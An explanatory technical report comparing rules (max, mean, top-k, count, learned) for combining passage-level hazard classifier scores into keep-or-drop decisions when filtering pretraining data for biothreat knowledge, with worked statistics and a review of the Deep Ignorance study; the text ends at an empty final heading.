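# How passage-level hazard scores are combined to keep or drop training documents

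## Why must a filter combine passage scores into one decision?

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected texts from a language model's training data before training begins, so that the model never learns what those texts contain. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text called the corpus. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a page of English prose has several hundred. A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page, a scientific paper, a court filing, or sometimes a whole book. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used a corpus of about 500 billion tokens in some 410 million documents, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document on average.

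The knowledge at issue could help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers can train a finished model to refuse questions about it, but anyone who holds the model's weights can undo that with a little further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on filtered text resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat-related material, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's gain over chance.

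Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). OpenAI's documentation for its open-weights model mentions filtering for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as Fortune reported in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that companies avoid revealing the details of their pretraining. The published evidence on how to combine scores therefore comes from a fairly small number of open papers.

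### Scores and thresholds

A hazard classifier is a model, usually a small one, that estimates how likely a stretch of text is to contain the dangerous material. Its output, the hazard score, usually lies between 0 and 1. The filter drops text that scores above a threshold and keeps the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text.

It is safer to treat the classifier's score as a ranking than as a probability. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, far below the 0.5 that a newcomer might expect. In the second, smaller stage of their training, which used a mixture rich in scientific text, this removed 4.96% of documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. Thresholds also mean little away from the classifier they were used with. Chen and colleagues, who used a different classifier, reported their main result at 0.939.

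Classifiers are small because they have to process so much text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general model working from written instructions, performed best on Chen and colleagues' synthetic test documents, but running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. O'Brien and colleagues also screened documents with a keyword list first, and their classifier processed only those containing at least two suspicious terms. Building and running their whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

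### Why long documents arrive in pieces

Every classifier of this type has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. BERT, a widely used text model from 2018, has a window of 512 tokens. ModernBERT, the more recent model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned, has a window of 8,192. The model compares each token with every other, so the time and memory it needs grow with the square of the text's length (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers*). A document of 131,072 tokens fills sixteen ModernBERT windows, and reading it all at once would take sixteen times as many comparisons as reading the sixteen pieces separately.

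Most documents in a corpus are short, but the long ones can hold a very large part of its text. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 337 tokens for web pages and 1,292 for PDF files in a collection from German university websites. Documents of at least 131,072 tokens hold a quarter of that collection's tokens. This share is probably higher than for the web at large, because university sites host many theses and reports, but other sources also contain many long documents. In *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a collection that includes court filings, patents and government publications, more than one document in six exceeds 8,000 tokens.

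Dong and colleagues describe several ways to handle documents longer than the classifier's window. The simplest is truncation, which means reading only the opening, but a hazard filter that did this would let a dangerous paragraph on page 40 into training. Another is to pick out the important stretches and read only those, but then something has to find the dangerous stretch before the classifier reads it, and finding it is what the classifier is for. The remaining option is to split the document into passages (many papers call them chunks), each short enough for the classifier to read in one go. Splitting covers the whole text, but the classifier scores each passage without the context of the others, and a boundary may fall in the middle of the paragraph that matters. Letting neighbouring passages overlap partly fixes this.

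After splitting a document into passages, the filter has a score for each passage, but it needs a single decision because these pipelines keep or drop whole documents. (A filter can also remove only the offending passage, an option discussed later with the costs of error.) An aggregation rule is the function that turns the list of scores into that decision. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the scores of a document's n passages and t the threshold on the document's score.

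| Rule | How it reaches a decision |
|---|---|
| Max rule | The document's score is its highest passage score, so one passage above t is enough to drop it. |
| Mean rule | The document's score is the average of all n passage scores. |
| Top-k rule | The document's score is the average of its k highest passage scores. |
| Count rule | The filter drops the document when at least m passages, or a set fraction of them, score above a cut-off c. |
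| Learned rule | Multiple-instance learning fits the rule to example documents that carry one label each, while the passages inside them carry none. |

The max and mean rules are special cases of the top-k rule, with k = 1 and k = n. The max rule is also a count rule with m = 1 and c as its threshold. Published filters use different rules. O'Brien and colleagues drop a document if any passage passes the threshold. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) averages the passages inside the classifier, before it produces a score. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which filters for educational quality rather than hazards, averages the scores of 512-token passages.

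### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong by keeping a hazardous document or by dropping a benign one. Four rates describe how often this happens:

- Recall is the share of truly hazardous documents that the filter removes.
- Precision is the share of what the filter removes that is truly hazardous.
- The document false-positive rate is the share of benign documents that the filter drops.
- The passage false-positive rate is the share of benign passages that score above the threshold, whatever then happens to the documents around them.

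Glarou and Jaggi traded recall for precision. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and they needed a set of documents that were almost certainly medical because they would train their model against every document in it. At a threshold of 0.75, about 94% of the documents in the set were medical (a precision of 0.94), but the set left out about 49% of the medical documents in the test data (a recall of 0.51).

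The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02% on one of their test sets. Together with the accuracy they report, these figures imply that the list flagged about 69% of the benign test documents. Over the real pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. The benign test documents were largely biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged once, so they were among the hardest benign documents to classify. A filter's false-positive rate can therefore change a great deal depending on which benign texts are used to measure it.

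Precision also depends on how rare the hazardous material is. Suppose one document in a thousand is hazardous, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a document false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million documents, it removes 900 of the 1,000 hazardous ones and 9,990 benign ones. Its precision is only about 8%, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate. The later comparisons therefore hold the document false-positive rate fixed and measure each rule's recall.

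These rates can be counted in tokens instead of documents, and the two counts can differ widely. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) studied 7.9 million PDF files from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training corpora. Files of more than 50 pages were 5.00% of the documents but held 53.53% of the tokens, so a filter that dropped exactly those files would remove more than half of the text. Since the model trains on tokens, the share of tokens dropped is closer to the real loss. The kind of document a rule tends to drop by mistake also matters, because wrongly dropping a book removes several hundred times as much text as wrongly dropping a short web page.

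### Three documents

This report compares the rules on the same three documents. Each has 20 passages of equal length. At 512 tokens a passage, that is about 10,000 tokens, the length of a longish research article. The scores are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Document | What it contains | Passage scores | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A harmless text with one dangerous paragraph | one at 0.90, nineteen at 0.02 | drop |
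| B | A benign text on a nearby subject | one at 0.55, nineteen at 0.15 | keep |
| D | Hazardous content spread thinly through the whole text | all twenty at 0.35 | drop |

Document A might be a long history of a chemical company with a working recipe in one footnote. Document B might be a veterinary handbook whose vocabulary raises every passage's score a little and whose chapter on one livestock disease raises a single score a lot. The hazard in document D is diffuse, so none of its twenty passages would alarm someone who read it alone, but someone who worked through all of them would learn something dangerous.

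Document A also shows why it matters whether errors are counted by document or by token. Dropping it is the correct decision, so the filter has made no error by document, but 95% of the tokens it removed were harmless. Rathi and Radford make this argument against filtering whole documents. They also think small fragments matter to the model, because the developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could get some basic French out of it even though it was trained on English documents with only occasional short stretches of French.

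### A simple statistical model

Three documents can show how a rule behaves but not how often it behaves that way, so the later sections use a small model of how scores vary. Each benign passage gets a score drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of every other passage. A dangerous passage gets a score from a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. These scores can be negative or larger than 1, so they correspond to the raw number inside a classifier before its last step converts it to a value between 0 and 1. That step preserves the order of the passages, but averaging scores before it can give a different result from averaging them after it.

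For each rule and document length n, the model sets the threshold to drop exactly 1% of benign documents of that length, so the rules differ only in recall. When a document has a single passage, all the rules agree. The threshold is then 2.33, which a standard normal score exceeds 1% of the time and a dangerous passage exceeds about 95% of the time. Recall therefore starts at about 95% for every rule and changes as documents get longer.

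A filter that drops 1% of benign documents at every length also drops 1% of benign tokens on average, so the rate is the same whether we count documents or tokens. Real filters don't usually fix the rate at each length. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, applied one threshold to every passage of every document, long or short. Even 1% of a corpus the size of theirs would be about four million documents.

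The model makes filtering look easier than it is in at least two respects. With a gap of 4 between the means, a dangerous passage outscores a benign one about 99.8% of the time. Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier got the equivalent comparison between whole documents right 98% of the time, which would be a gap of about 2.9 under the same normal assumption. The assumption that passages are independent is more doubtful. Passages from one document share a subject, an author and a vocabulary, and their scores tend to rise and fall together, as they do in the veterinary handbook. Twenty such passages provide less evidence than twenty independent draws, and this does not weaken all the rules in the same way.

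## What happens when one high-scoring passage is enough to drop a document?

The max rule gives a document the score of its highest-scoring passage, so the filter drops the document exactly when at least one passage scores above the threshold t. The rule is therefore also called the any-passage rule.

The rule suits the case that worries developers most, a single dangerous paragraph in a long harmless text. Adding benign passages to a document can never lower its highest score. Document A, the company history with a recipe in one footnote, scores 0.90 at 20 passages and would still score 0.90 at 2,000. Averaging would dilute the footnote, but the max rule ignores everything except the worst passage. (Dilution can still happen inside a passage, if the recipe fills only a small part of what the classifier reads in one go.)

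Document B, the veterinary handbook, scores 0.55 under the max rule, and document D, whose hazard is spread thinly, scores 0.35. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.90 correctly drops A and keeps B, but wrongly keeps D. A threshold below 0.35 would catch D but also drop the handbook. No threshold gets all three documents right, because the max rule scores the harmless handbook higher than D.

A statistical argument also supports the max rule. Suppose a document contains either no dangerous passage or exactly one, in an unknown position, and scores follow the normal model described earlier (benign passages around 0, dangerous ones around 4). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two hypotheses, implies that the filter should compare the average of exp(4sᵢ − 8) over all passages with a threshold. A passage that scores 4 adds about 2,981 to the sum, one that scores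 2 adds 1, and one that scores 0 adds about 0.0003. The highest score dominates the sum, so the max rule performs almost as well as the best possible rule. This argument fails when the hazard covers several passages, as it does in document D.

### How false positives grow with length

The weakness of the max rule is that every additional passage gives a benign document another chance to be dropped. Let a be the passage false-positive rate at the threshold t. A single benign passage stays below the threshold with probability 1 − a. If the passages are independent, all n of them stay below it with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the filter wrongly drops the document with probability

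1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

While n × a is small, a benign document's chance of being dropped is close to n × a, so a document with ten times as many passages is about ten times as likely to be dropped. With a at 0.1%, the filter drops 0.1% of benign documents with one passage, 1.0% of those with 10, 9.5% of those with 100 and 63% of those with 1,000. A benign document has a 50% chance of being dropped at about 693 passages, which at 512 tokens a passage is roughly 355,000 tokens, the length of a very long book.

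The filter loses a larger share of tokens than of documents, because it is more likely to wrongly drop long documents. In Foppiano's collection of PDF files, the 5% that ran to more than 50 pages held over half of the tokens, so they were on average about 22 times as long as the rest. Suppose for simplicity that every short file has 5 passages, every long one has 110, and all are benign. If the false-positive rate per passage, a, is 0.1%, the max rule drops 0.5% of the short files and 10.4% of the long ones. In total, it drops about 1% of the documents and 5.8% of the tokens.

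The result also depends on how the corpus divides text into documents. If a journal issue with ten articles is stored as one document, a single flagged passage removes all ten, but if each article is stored separately, it removes only one.

### Passages that rise and fall together

The formula assumes that passages are independent, but passages from the same document are not, so it gives too high a document false-positive rate. If all passages in a document had the same score, the rate would equal a regardless of the document's length. Real documents lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

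To put a number on it, suppose each benign score is the sum of a part shared by the whole document and a part peculiar to the passage, with each part supplying half the variance (a correlation of 0.5 between any two passages). Integrating over the shared part gives these rates for a = 0.1%:

| Passages in a benign document | Dropped if passages are independent | Dropped if the correlation is 0.5 |
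|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 14% |

So correlation slows the growth considerably but does not stop it. It also changes which documents the filter loses. These are now mostly documents whose shared part is high, meaning long benign texts on subjects close to the hazardous one, such as virology textbooks, histories of epidemics and the veterinary handbook. If passages were independent, the filter would lose a random sample of the long documents. A developer who wants the model to know ordinary biology may prefer that random loss, even if it is larger.

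### Raising the threshold for longer documents

The obvious remedy is to demand a higher score from passages in longer documents. Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests at once, and two of their standard corrections carry over directly. Let α be the document false-positive rate that the developer will accept. Setting 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ equal to α and solving for a gives

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n),

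which is the Šidák correction. The Bonferroni correction is the simpler a = α/n. At these values the two hardly differ. For α = 1% and 100 passages, Šidák allows a passage false-positive rate of 0.01005% and Bonferroni 0.01%. The practical difference is that Šidák's formula is exact for independent passages, whereas Bonferroni's guarantees a rate of at most α however the passages depend on each other, since the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

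The price is recall. In the normal model, where the document false-positive rate stays at 1% for every length, the threshold and the chance of catching one dangerous passage are as follows:

| Passages | Allowed passage false-positive rate | Threshold | Chance that the dangerous passage exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | 40% |

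The filter sometimes drops a hazardous document because one of its benign passages scores above the threshold, so the rule's recall is higher than the figure in the last column by less than one percentage point. For documents of 20 passages, like A, B and D, the threshold is 3.29 and the chance is 76%.

These figures depend heavily on how well the classifier separates the two kinds of passage. With a gap of 2.9 between the means, the value implied by Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier, the chances fall to 72%, 43%, 21% and 9%. Keeping 95% recall at 1,000 passages would take a gap of about 5.9. The max rule is close to the best possible rule for a single dangerous passage, so recovering much of this loss requires a better classifier rather than a different rule.

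Checking that a corrected threshold works also takes many benign passages. If a classifier flags none of N benign test passages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence). A developer therefore needs about 3,000 benign passages to confirm a rate of 0.1%, and about 300,000 to confirm the 0.001% that a 1,000-passage document requires. The normal model can also underestimate how often benign passages get extreme scores. If a classifier gives one benign passage in a thousand a score near its maximum because of odd vocabulary or formatting, no threshold below those scores will bring the rate below 0.1%.

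Correlation between passage scores makes both corrections stricter than necessary. With 1,000 passages and the correlation of 0.5 used above, the threshold of 4.26 drops about 0.5% of benign documents instead of the intended 1%, so the filter loses recall unnecessarily. It would probably be better to set the threshold from data. For each document length, this means scoring benign documents, recording each one's highest passage score, and choosing the value that 1% of them exceed. This method doesn't assume independence, but it requires several hundred long benign documents that someone has checked.

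It is harder to decide whether to correct for length at all. A dangerous paragraph presumably teaches the model much the same thing in a web page as in a book, yet with a corrected threshold the filter may drop the web page and keep the book. Anyone who knew the rule could hide a recipe by surrounding it with enough harmless text, which the max rule was supposed to prevent. But dropping a book loses hundreds of times as much harmless text as dropping a page. If the harm from one leaked paragraph is fixed and the loss from dropping a document grows with its length, it makes sense to require stronger evidence before dropping a longer document, even if false-positive rates are not a concern. A developer who fears a single leak enough will keep one threshold and accept the loss of long documents. Requiring more than one flagged passage also reduces the losses, but it lets documents like A through.

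### The any-passage rule in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of a hazard filter that uses the max rule. Their filter applies the same threshold to passages from every document. It has two stages, and only the second uses the max rule.

The first stage uses a list of 6,178 terms. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model from Meta, extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as close to biothreat work, then check that each keyword on its own pointed to biological risk. They kept only terms with at least 40% of their appearances in the labelled papers rather than in general biology papers. A random sample of the list still includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in a lot of harmless writing.

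On a test set of papers from the benchmark's collections, the list had a precision of 58.28% and a recall of 98.02%. Adding web documents that Llama had labelled lowered precision to the 44.02% mentioned earlier, while recall stayed at about 98%.

Documents with two or more listed terms, fewer than a tenth of the total, go to the second stage, a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large. The researchers trained this classifier on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 counted as biothreat-related. Because the expert-labelled texts were nearly all scientific papers, the researchers used a smaller Llama model to rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web documents that the keyword list had flagged, with labels from Llama 3.3 70B. The description of this stage gives the 8,192-token window but not the length of the passages or whether they overlap.

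In the second, smaller stage of the model's training, the 0.0105 threshold mentioned earlier removed 4.96% of documents and the 0.5 threshold removed 2.02%. The keyword list had sent 9.36% of documents to the classifier, so the classifier rejected just over half of those at the lower threshold and about a fifth at the higher one. In the main stage, the 0.5 threshold removed only 0.94% of documents, while the keyword list without the classifier removed 8.42%.

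### What the filtered models still knew

To measure the filters' effects, O'Brien and colleagues trained a separate 6.9-billion-parameter model for each combination, always on 550 billion tokens. They tested for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts closely related to bioweapons work. Models can often guess its answers without knowing any biology, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

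The scores below come from the paper and from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page for the released baseline model, which adds scores for the filter with the 0.5 threshold. "List" means the filter dropped every document the keyword list flagged, and a number is the threshold the classifier used to review those documents. The last column is the average score on four general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

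| Main stage | Second stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of the two | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 33.70% | 55.83% |
| 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| 0.0105 | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |
| List | 0.0105 | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| List | List | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |

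Models trained with the four stricter filters score within about one point of each other on hazardous knowledge. With 868 questions, chance alone moves a score of 35% by about 1.6 points either way, so these results don't show how the four filters rank. The difference between no filter and any filter is much larger.

The row for the 0.5 threshold is probably the most informative. This filter removed about a ninth as many main-stage documents as the keyword list did, yet it lowered hazardous knowledge by 6.0 points, compared with the list's 9.8. Most of the effect therefore came from removing the documents the classifier was most confident about, and removing more text led to a smaller additional reduction.

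The general scores are harder to interpret. They vary by more than two points, but nearly all the variation comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 63.03% on LAMBADA before the second stage of training and 47.08% after it, so differences of a few points on it mean little. MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, was steadier, at 44.92% without a filter, 43.21% with the list in both stages, and 44.82% with the list followed by the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much. A developer who agrees has less reason to worry about the max rule's false positives.

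On the plain tests, circuit breaking did better than filtering. This method, applied after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, and its best version brought the average down to 25.93% without any filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was general Wikipedia articles. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also stayed below the unfiltered one after the long training on biothreat material described earlier. But they answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a text containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model reduced this problem, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with a helpful text in the prompt.

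### How far the study tests the rule

All of these variants use the same rule for combining passages, so comparing them doesn't show what a different rule would have done. The choice of rule probably made little difference for this corpus, though. If the passages were about as long as ModernBERT's 8,192-token window, most documents had only one passage, and every rule gives the same answer for those. Documents in the main stage averaged only about 1,220 tokens. With that average, at most 15% of them could exceed 8,192 tokens, and the true share is probably far smaller. The average was about 560 tokens in the second stage and about 370, the length of an abstract, in the collection of academic texts.

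O'Brien and colleagues write that "many documents exceed ModernBERT's context window", though even 1% of 410 million documents would be many. The documents that reached the classifier were probably longer than average, because the keyword list doesn't adjust for length. Suppose that listed terms appear at random in harmless text, once per 10,000 tokens on average, and that every mention counts. A document of 1,220 tokens would then contain two or more about 0.7% of the time, and one ten times as long about 34% of the time. The list therefore does little to protect long harmless documents, and whether they are kept depends on the classifier and the max rule.

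The classifier's errors on those documents may have been common. A passage false-positive rate of 0.1% is plausible for text in general, but the classifier read only text that the keyword list had already flagged, and its threshold was very low, at 0.0105. If a fifth of the benign passages in such documents scored above that threshold, and the passages were independent, the filter would drop 97% of benign documents with 16 passages. We don't know whether anything like this happened, because the researchers did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpora, where labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

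O'Brien and colleagues looked at samples of what the filter removed. Some were biomedical abstracts of the kind it was meant to catch. Others were an oil-price report that mentioned the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect compiled code. These three mistakes come from a rough classifier and a low threshold. Each text is short enough to fit easily in a single window, so the mistakes would have happened under any aggregation rule. O'Brien and colleagues kept their verdict that the filters "likely have high false-positive rates" in the version they published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

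The study leaves open both the benefits and the drawbacks of the max rule. The keyword list's 98% recall was measured on test documents that were mostly whole papers on biothreat subjects, or rewrites of them, and such texts contain many listed terms throughout. A dangerous paragraph in an otherwise unrelated document might contain only one listed term, in which case the filter would never pass the document to the classifier. The classifier was also trained mainly on documents that were hazardous or harmless as a whole. The study did not test how often the filter finds a single hazardous passage planted in a long benign text, which is the case the max rule is meant to handle.

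## What is gained and lost by averaging all the passages, or only the highest few?

The mean rule gives a document the average of all its passage scores, so no single passage can decide the outcome alone. For scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the document's score is

M = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Splitting a document usually leaves a short passage at the end, and the plain average gives it as much weight as a full passage. For example, a document of 1,100 tokens splits into two passages of 512 tokens and one of 76. If the full passages score 0.02 and the short one scores 0.90, the plain average is 0.31, although the short passage holds only 7% of the text. Weighting each score sᵢ by the passage's length ℓᵢ, so that M = Σℓᵢsᵢ / Σℓᵢ, gives 0.08. Weighting stops an odd score on a footer or the end of a reference list from dominating a short document, but it also makes a short, dangerous last paragraph easier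 to miss. The two averages are the same when passages are equally long, as they are in the examples below.

### How one dangerous passage disappears

Suppose one passage scores h and the other n − 1 passages score b on average. Then

M = b + (h − b) / n.

Under averaging, a dangerous passage raises the document's score by (h − b)/n, where h is that passage's score, b is the score of each other passage, and n is the number of passages. Doubling the document's length therefore halves the passage's effect, which is called dilution. Document A, the company history with a recipe in one footnote, scores 0.02 + 0.88/20 = 0.064. Document B, the harmless veterinary handbook, scores 0.17, so any threshold that drops the history also drops the handbook. If the history had 2,000 passages, it would score 0.0204, almost the same as the 0.02 it would score without the recipe.

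Averaging also makes the scores of benign documents vary less, which allows a lower threshold, but not low enough to offset the dilution of a dangerous passage's score. In the normal model (benign passages score around 0, dangerous ones around 4, all independent), the average of n benign scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the threshold that drops 1% of benign documents is 2.33/√n. One dangerous passage raises the average by 4/n, which shrinks faster than the threshold as n grows. Recall on such documents is Φ(4/√n − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

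| Passages | Threshold on the mean | Recall of one dangerous passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1% |

For documents with 1,000 passages, the rule catches hazardous documents barely more often than it drops benign ones, while the max rule still catches about 40% of the hazardous ones.

### When the hazard is spread out

The mean rule does much better than the max rule when every passage carries a little evidence. If a document has 100 passages and each score is shifted upward by 0.5, the shift is too small to see in any one passage, where chance alone moves scores by about 1. The average also rises by 0.5, but chance moves it by only 0.1, and the mean rule's threshold is 0.23. The mean rule catches over 99% of such documents, while the max rule catches about 6%.

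Both results depend on the sum of all the shifts in a document divided by √n. Recall reaches 95% when this quantity is about 4. If each dangerous passage contributes a shift of 4, the document needs about √n of them, or 10 passages out of 100 and 32 out of 1,000. The mean rule therefore suits documents that are hazardous throughout, such as a laboratory manual, and documents like D, in which no single passage looks alarming.

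The advantage depends heavily on passages being independent. Suppose again that a document's passages share half the variance of their scores. Averaging cannot remove the shared part, so the standard deviation of the mean never falls below about 0.71, even in a long document. With 100 passages the threshold rises to 1.65, and recall on the thinly hazardous documents falls from over 99% to about 5%, hardly better than the max rule's. A long benign text on a neighbouring subject also has a raised average, and the mean rule cannot distinguish it from a thinly hazardous document. How well the rule works on a document like D therefore depends on whether the classifier responds to the hazard itself or only to the subject.

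These figures assume that the developer lowers the threshold for longer documents. If the threshold stays at 2.33 for every length, the mean rule almost never drops a long benign document, whereas the max rule does so too often. But the mean rule also keeps nearly every long document with a few dangerous passages, and all those whose hazard is spread thinly. It would drop only long documents that are dangerous from beginning to end.

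### Averaging only the highest few

The top-k rule is a compromise. It sorts a document's scores from highest to lowest, s₍₁₎ ≥ s₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ s₍ₙ₎, and averages the first k of them:

T = (s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎) / k.

Averaging the k highest-scoring of a document's n passages is the max rule when k = 1 and the mean rule when k = n. For any k in between, a dangerous passage among the top k has a weight of 1/k in the score, however many benign passages surround it. The three documents score as follows:

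| Document | Right decision | Max | Top-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one dangerous paragraph | drop | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| B, benign text on a nearby subject | keep | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| D, hazard spread thinly | drop | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Only the top-3 rule puts both A and D above B, so a threshold of 0.30 gets all three documents right. The scores were chosen to produce this result, so the example doesn't show how often it happens. When the top k passages are averaged, A scores 0.02 + 0.88/k and B scores 0.15 + 0.40/k. A is ahead of B only if k is 3 or less, and D is ahead of B only if k is 3 or more. At k = 3, the gap between A and B is only 0.03. If B's highest passage scored 0.65 instead of 0.55, no value of k would put both A and D above B.

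The normal model gives a fairer comparison. The table below shows each rule's recall for documents of 100 passages when the rule drops 1% of benign documents. The top-3 figures are approximate.

| Rule | One dangerous passage | Three dangerous passages | All 100 passages raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 61% | 94% | 6% |
| Top-3 | 44% | 98% | 20% |
| Mean | 3% | 13% | over 99% |

The top-3 rule works best when the hazard fills three passages, and the max rule is not far behind. When only one passage is dangerous, the top-3 rule loses about 17 points of recall because two benign scores dilute the dangerous one. It also catches few of the thinly hazardous documents. Top-k therefore behaves much more like the max rule than the mean rule, and a small k protects against dilution but does little to catch documents like D.

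### Choosing k

The best k is roughly the number of passages that the dangerous material fills. A protocol of 1,500 tokens fills three or four passages of 512 tokens, while a recipe in a footnote fills one. Developers seldom know this number in advance, so they would have to try several values of k on labelled documents and compare recall at the same document false-positive rate. The labelled set needs long documents whose hazardous parts have realistic lengths. If it contains mainly documents that are hazardous from end to end, a large k will score best, and the resulting filter will miss hazardous footnotes.

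A developer could also set k as a share of the document, say the top 10% of passages. This suits documents whose hazardous part grows with their length, but it again dilutes a single dangerous passage in a long document. In a document of 1,000 passages, the score would average the top 100, so a single dangerous passage would have only a hundredth of the weight.

Some documents have fewer than k passages. If zeros filled the gaps, a web page with one passage that scores 0.80 would get 0.27 under the top-3 rule, which is below the threshold of 0.30 that sorted the three documents correctly. Averaging only the passages that exist avoids this mistake but makes the threshold harder to set. In the normal model, the top-3 threshold that drops 1% of benign documents is 2.33 for documents of one passage, 1.34 for three and about 2.94 for 100. It falls at first because averaging three scores reduces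 the noise, then rises because a longer document has more passages from which to pick the highest three. A single threshold for all lengths would therefore drop more than 1% of benign documents at some lengths and less than 1% at others.

### Averaging embeddings instead of scores

Many classifiers turn a passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content, and compute the score from that list. A filter can also average the embeddings of all the passages and score the result once, instead of scoring each passage and averaging the scores. Dong and colleagues describe this as a common way to handle long texts.

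The document classifier of Glarou and Jaggi works in this way. They split each document into passages that fill the window of an existing embedding model, scale each passage's embedding to length 1, and average them. A logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results, then produces the score. Its training labels came from a larger language model, which sorted 50,000 web documents by taking a majority vote over five answers. On 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi labelled by hand, those votes had an F1 of 0.89. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.)

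With this kind of classifier, averaging embeddings is a form of the mean rule that averages raw scores. If eᵢ is the embedding of passage i, w the weights and c a constant, then the raw score of the averaged embedding, w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + c, equals the average of the raw scores w·eᵢ + c. The classifier converts the raw score into a value between 0 and 1 only after the averaging, which changes the result for document A. Its scores of 0.90 and 0.02 correspond to raw scores of about 2.2 and −3.9. The average raw score across its passages is −3.6, which converts back to 0.027, whereas averaging the converted scores gave 0.064. Confidently benign passages have large negative raw scores, so they offset a dangerous passage more than they do when converted scores are averaged. If a neural network with several layers scores the averaged embedding, the equality no longer holds, though each passage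 still contributes only 1/n of the average.

On test documents, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier had an F1 of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.98 (the 98% success rate at comparing pairs of documents mentioned earlier). They used three cut-offs. The first gave the best F1 on a separate set of documents, but it would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus, which, with the F1 of 0.78, implies a precision of about 72%. For the filter itself they wanted higher recall, so they removed the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. This caught 99% of medical documents, with a precision of 45%. They used the strict cut-off of 0.75, described earlier, to select the documents they trained the model against.

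The 99% recall doesn't show whether dilution causes harm in the case that worries developers, because the labelling model was instructed to judge each document by its main subject rather than its vocabulary. A long history book with one page of clinical advice would count as non-medical, so keeping it would not lower the measured recall. Averaging is a sensible choice when the target is a subject, which usually runs through the whole document. Glarou and Jaggi could also accept losing a fifth of their corpus, while the biothreat filters of O'Brien and colleagues removed at most about a tenth.

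### What search engines found

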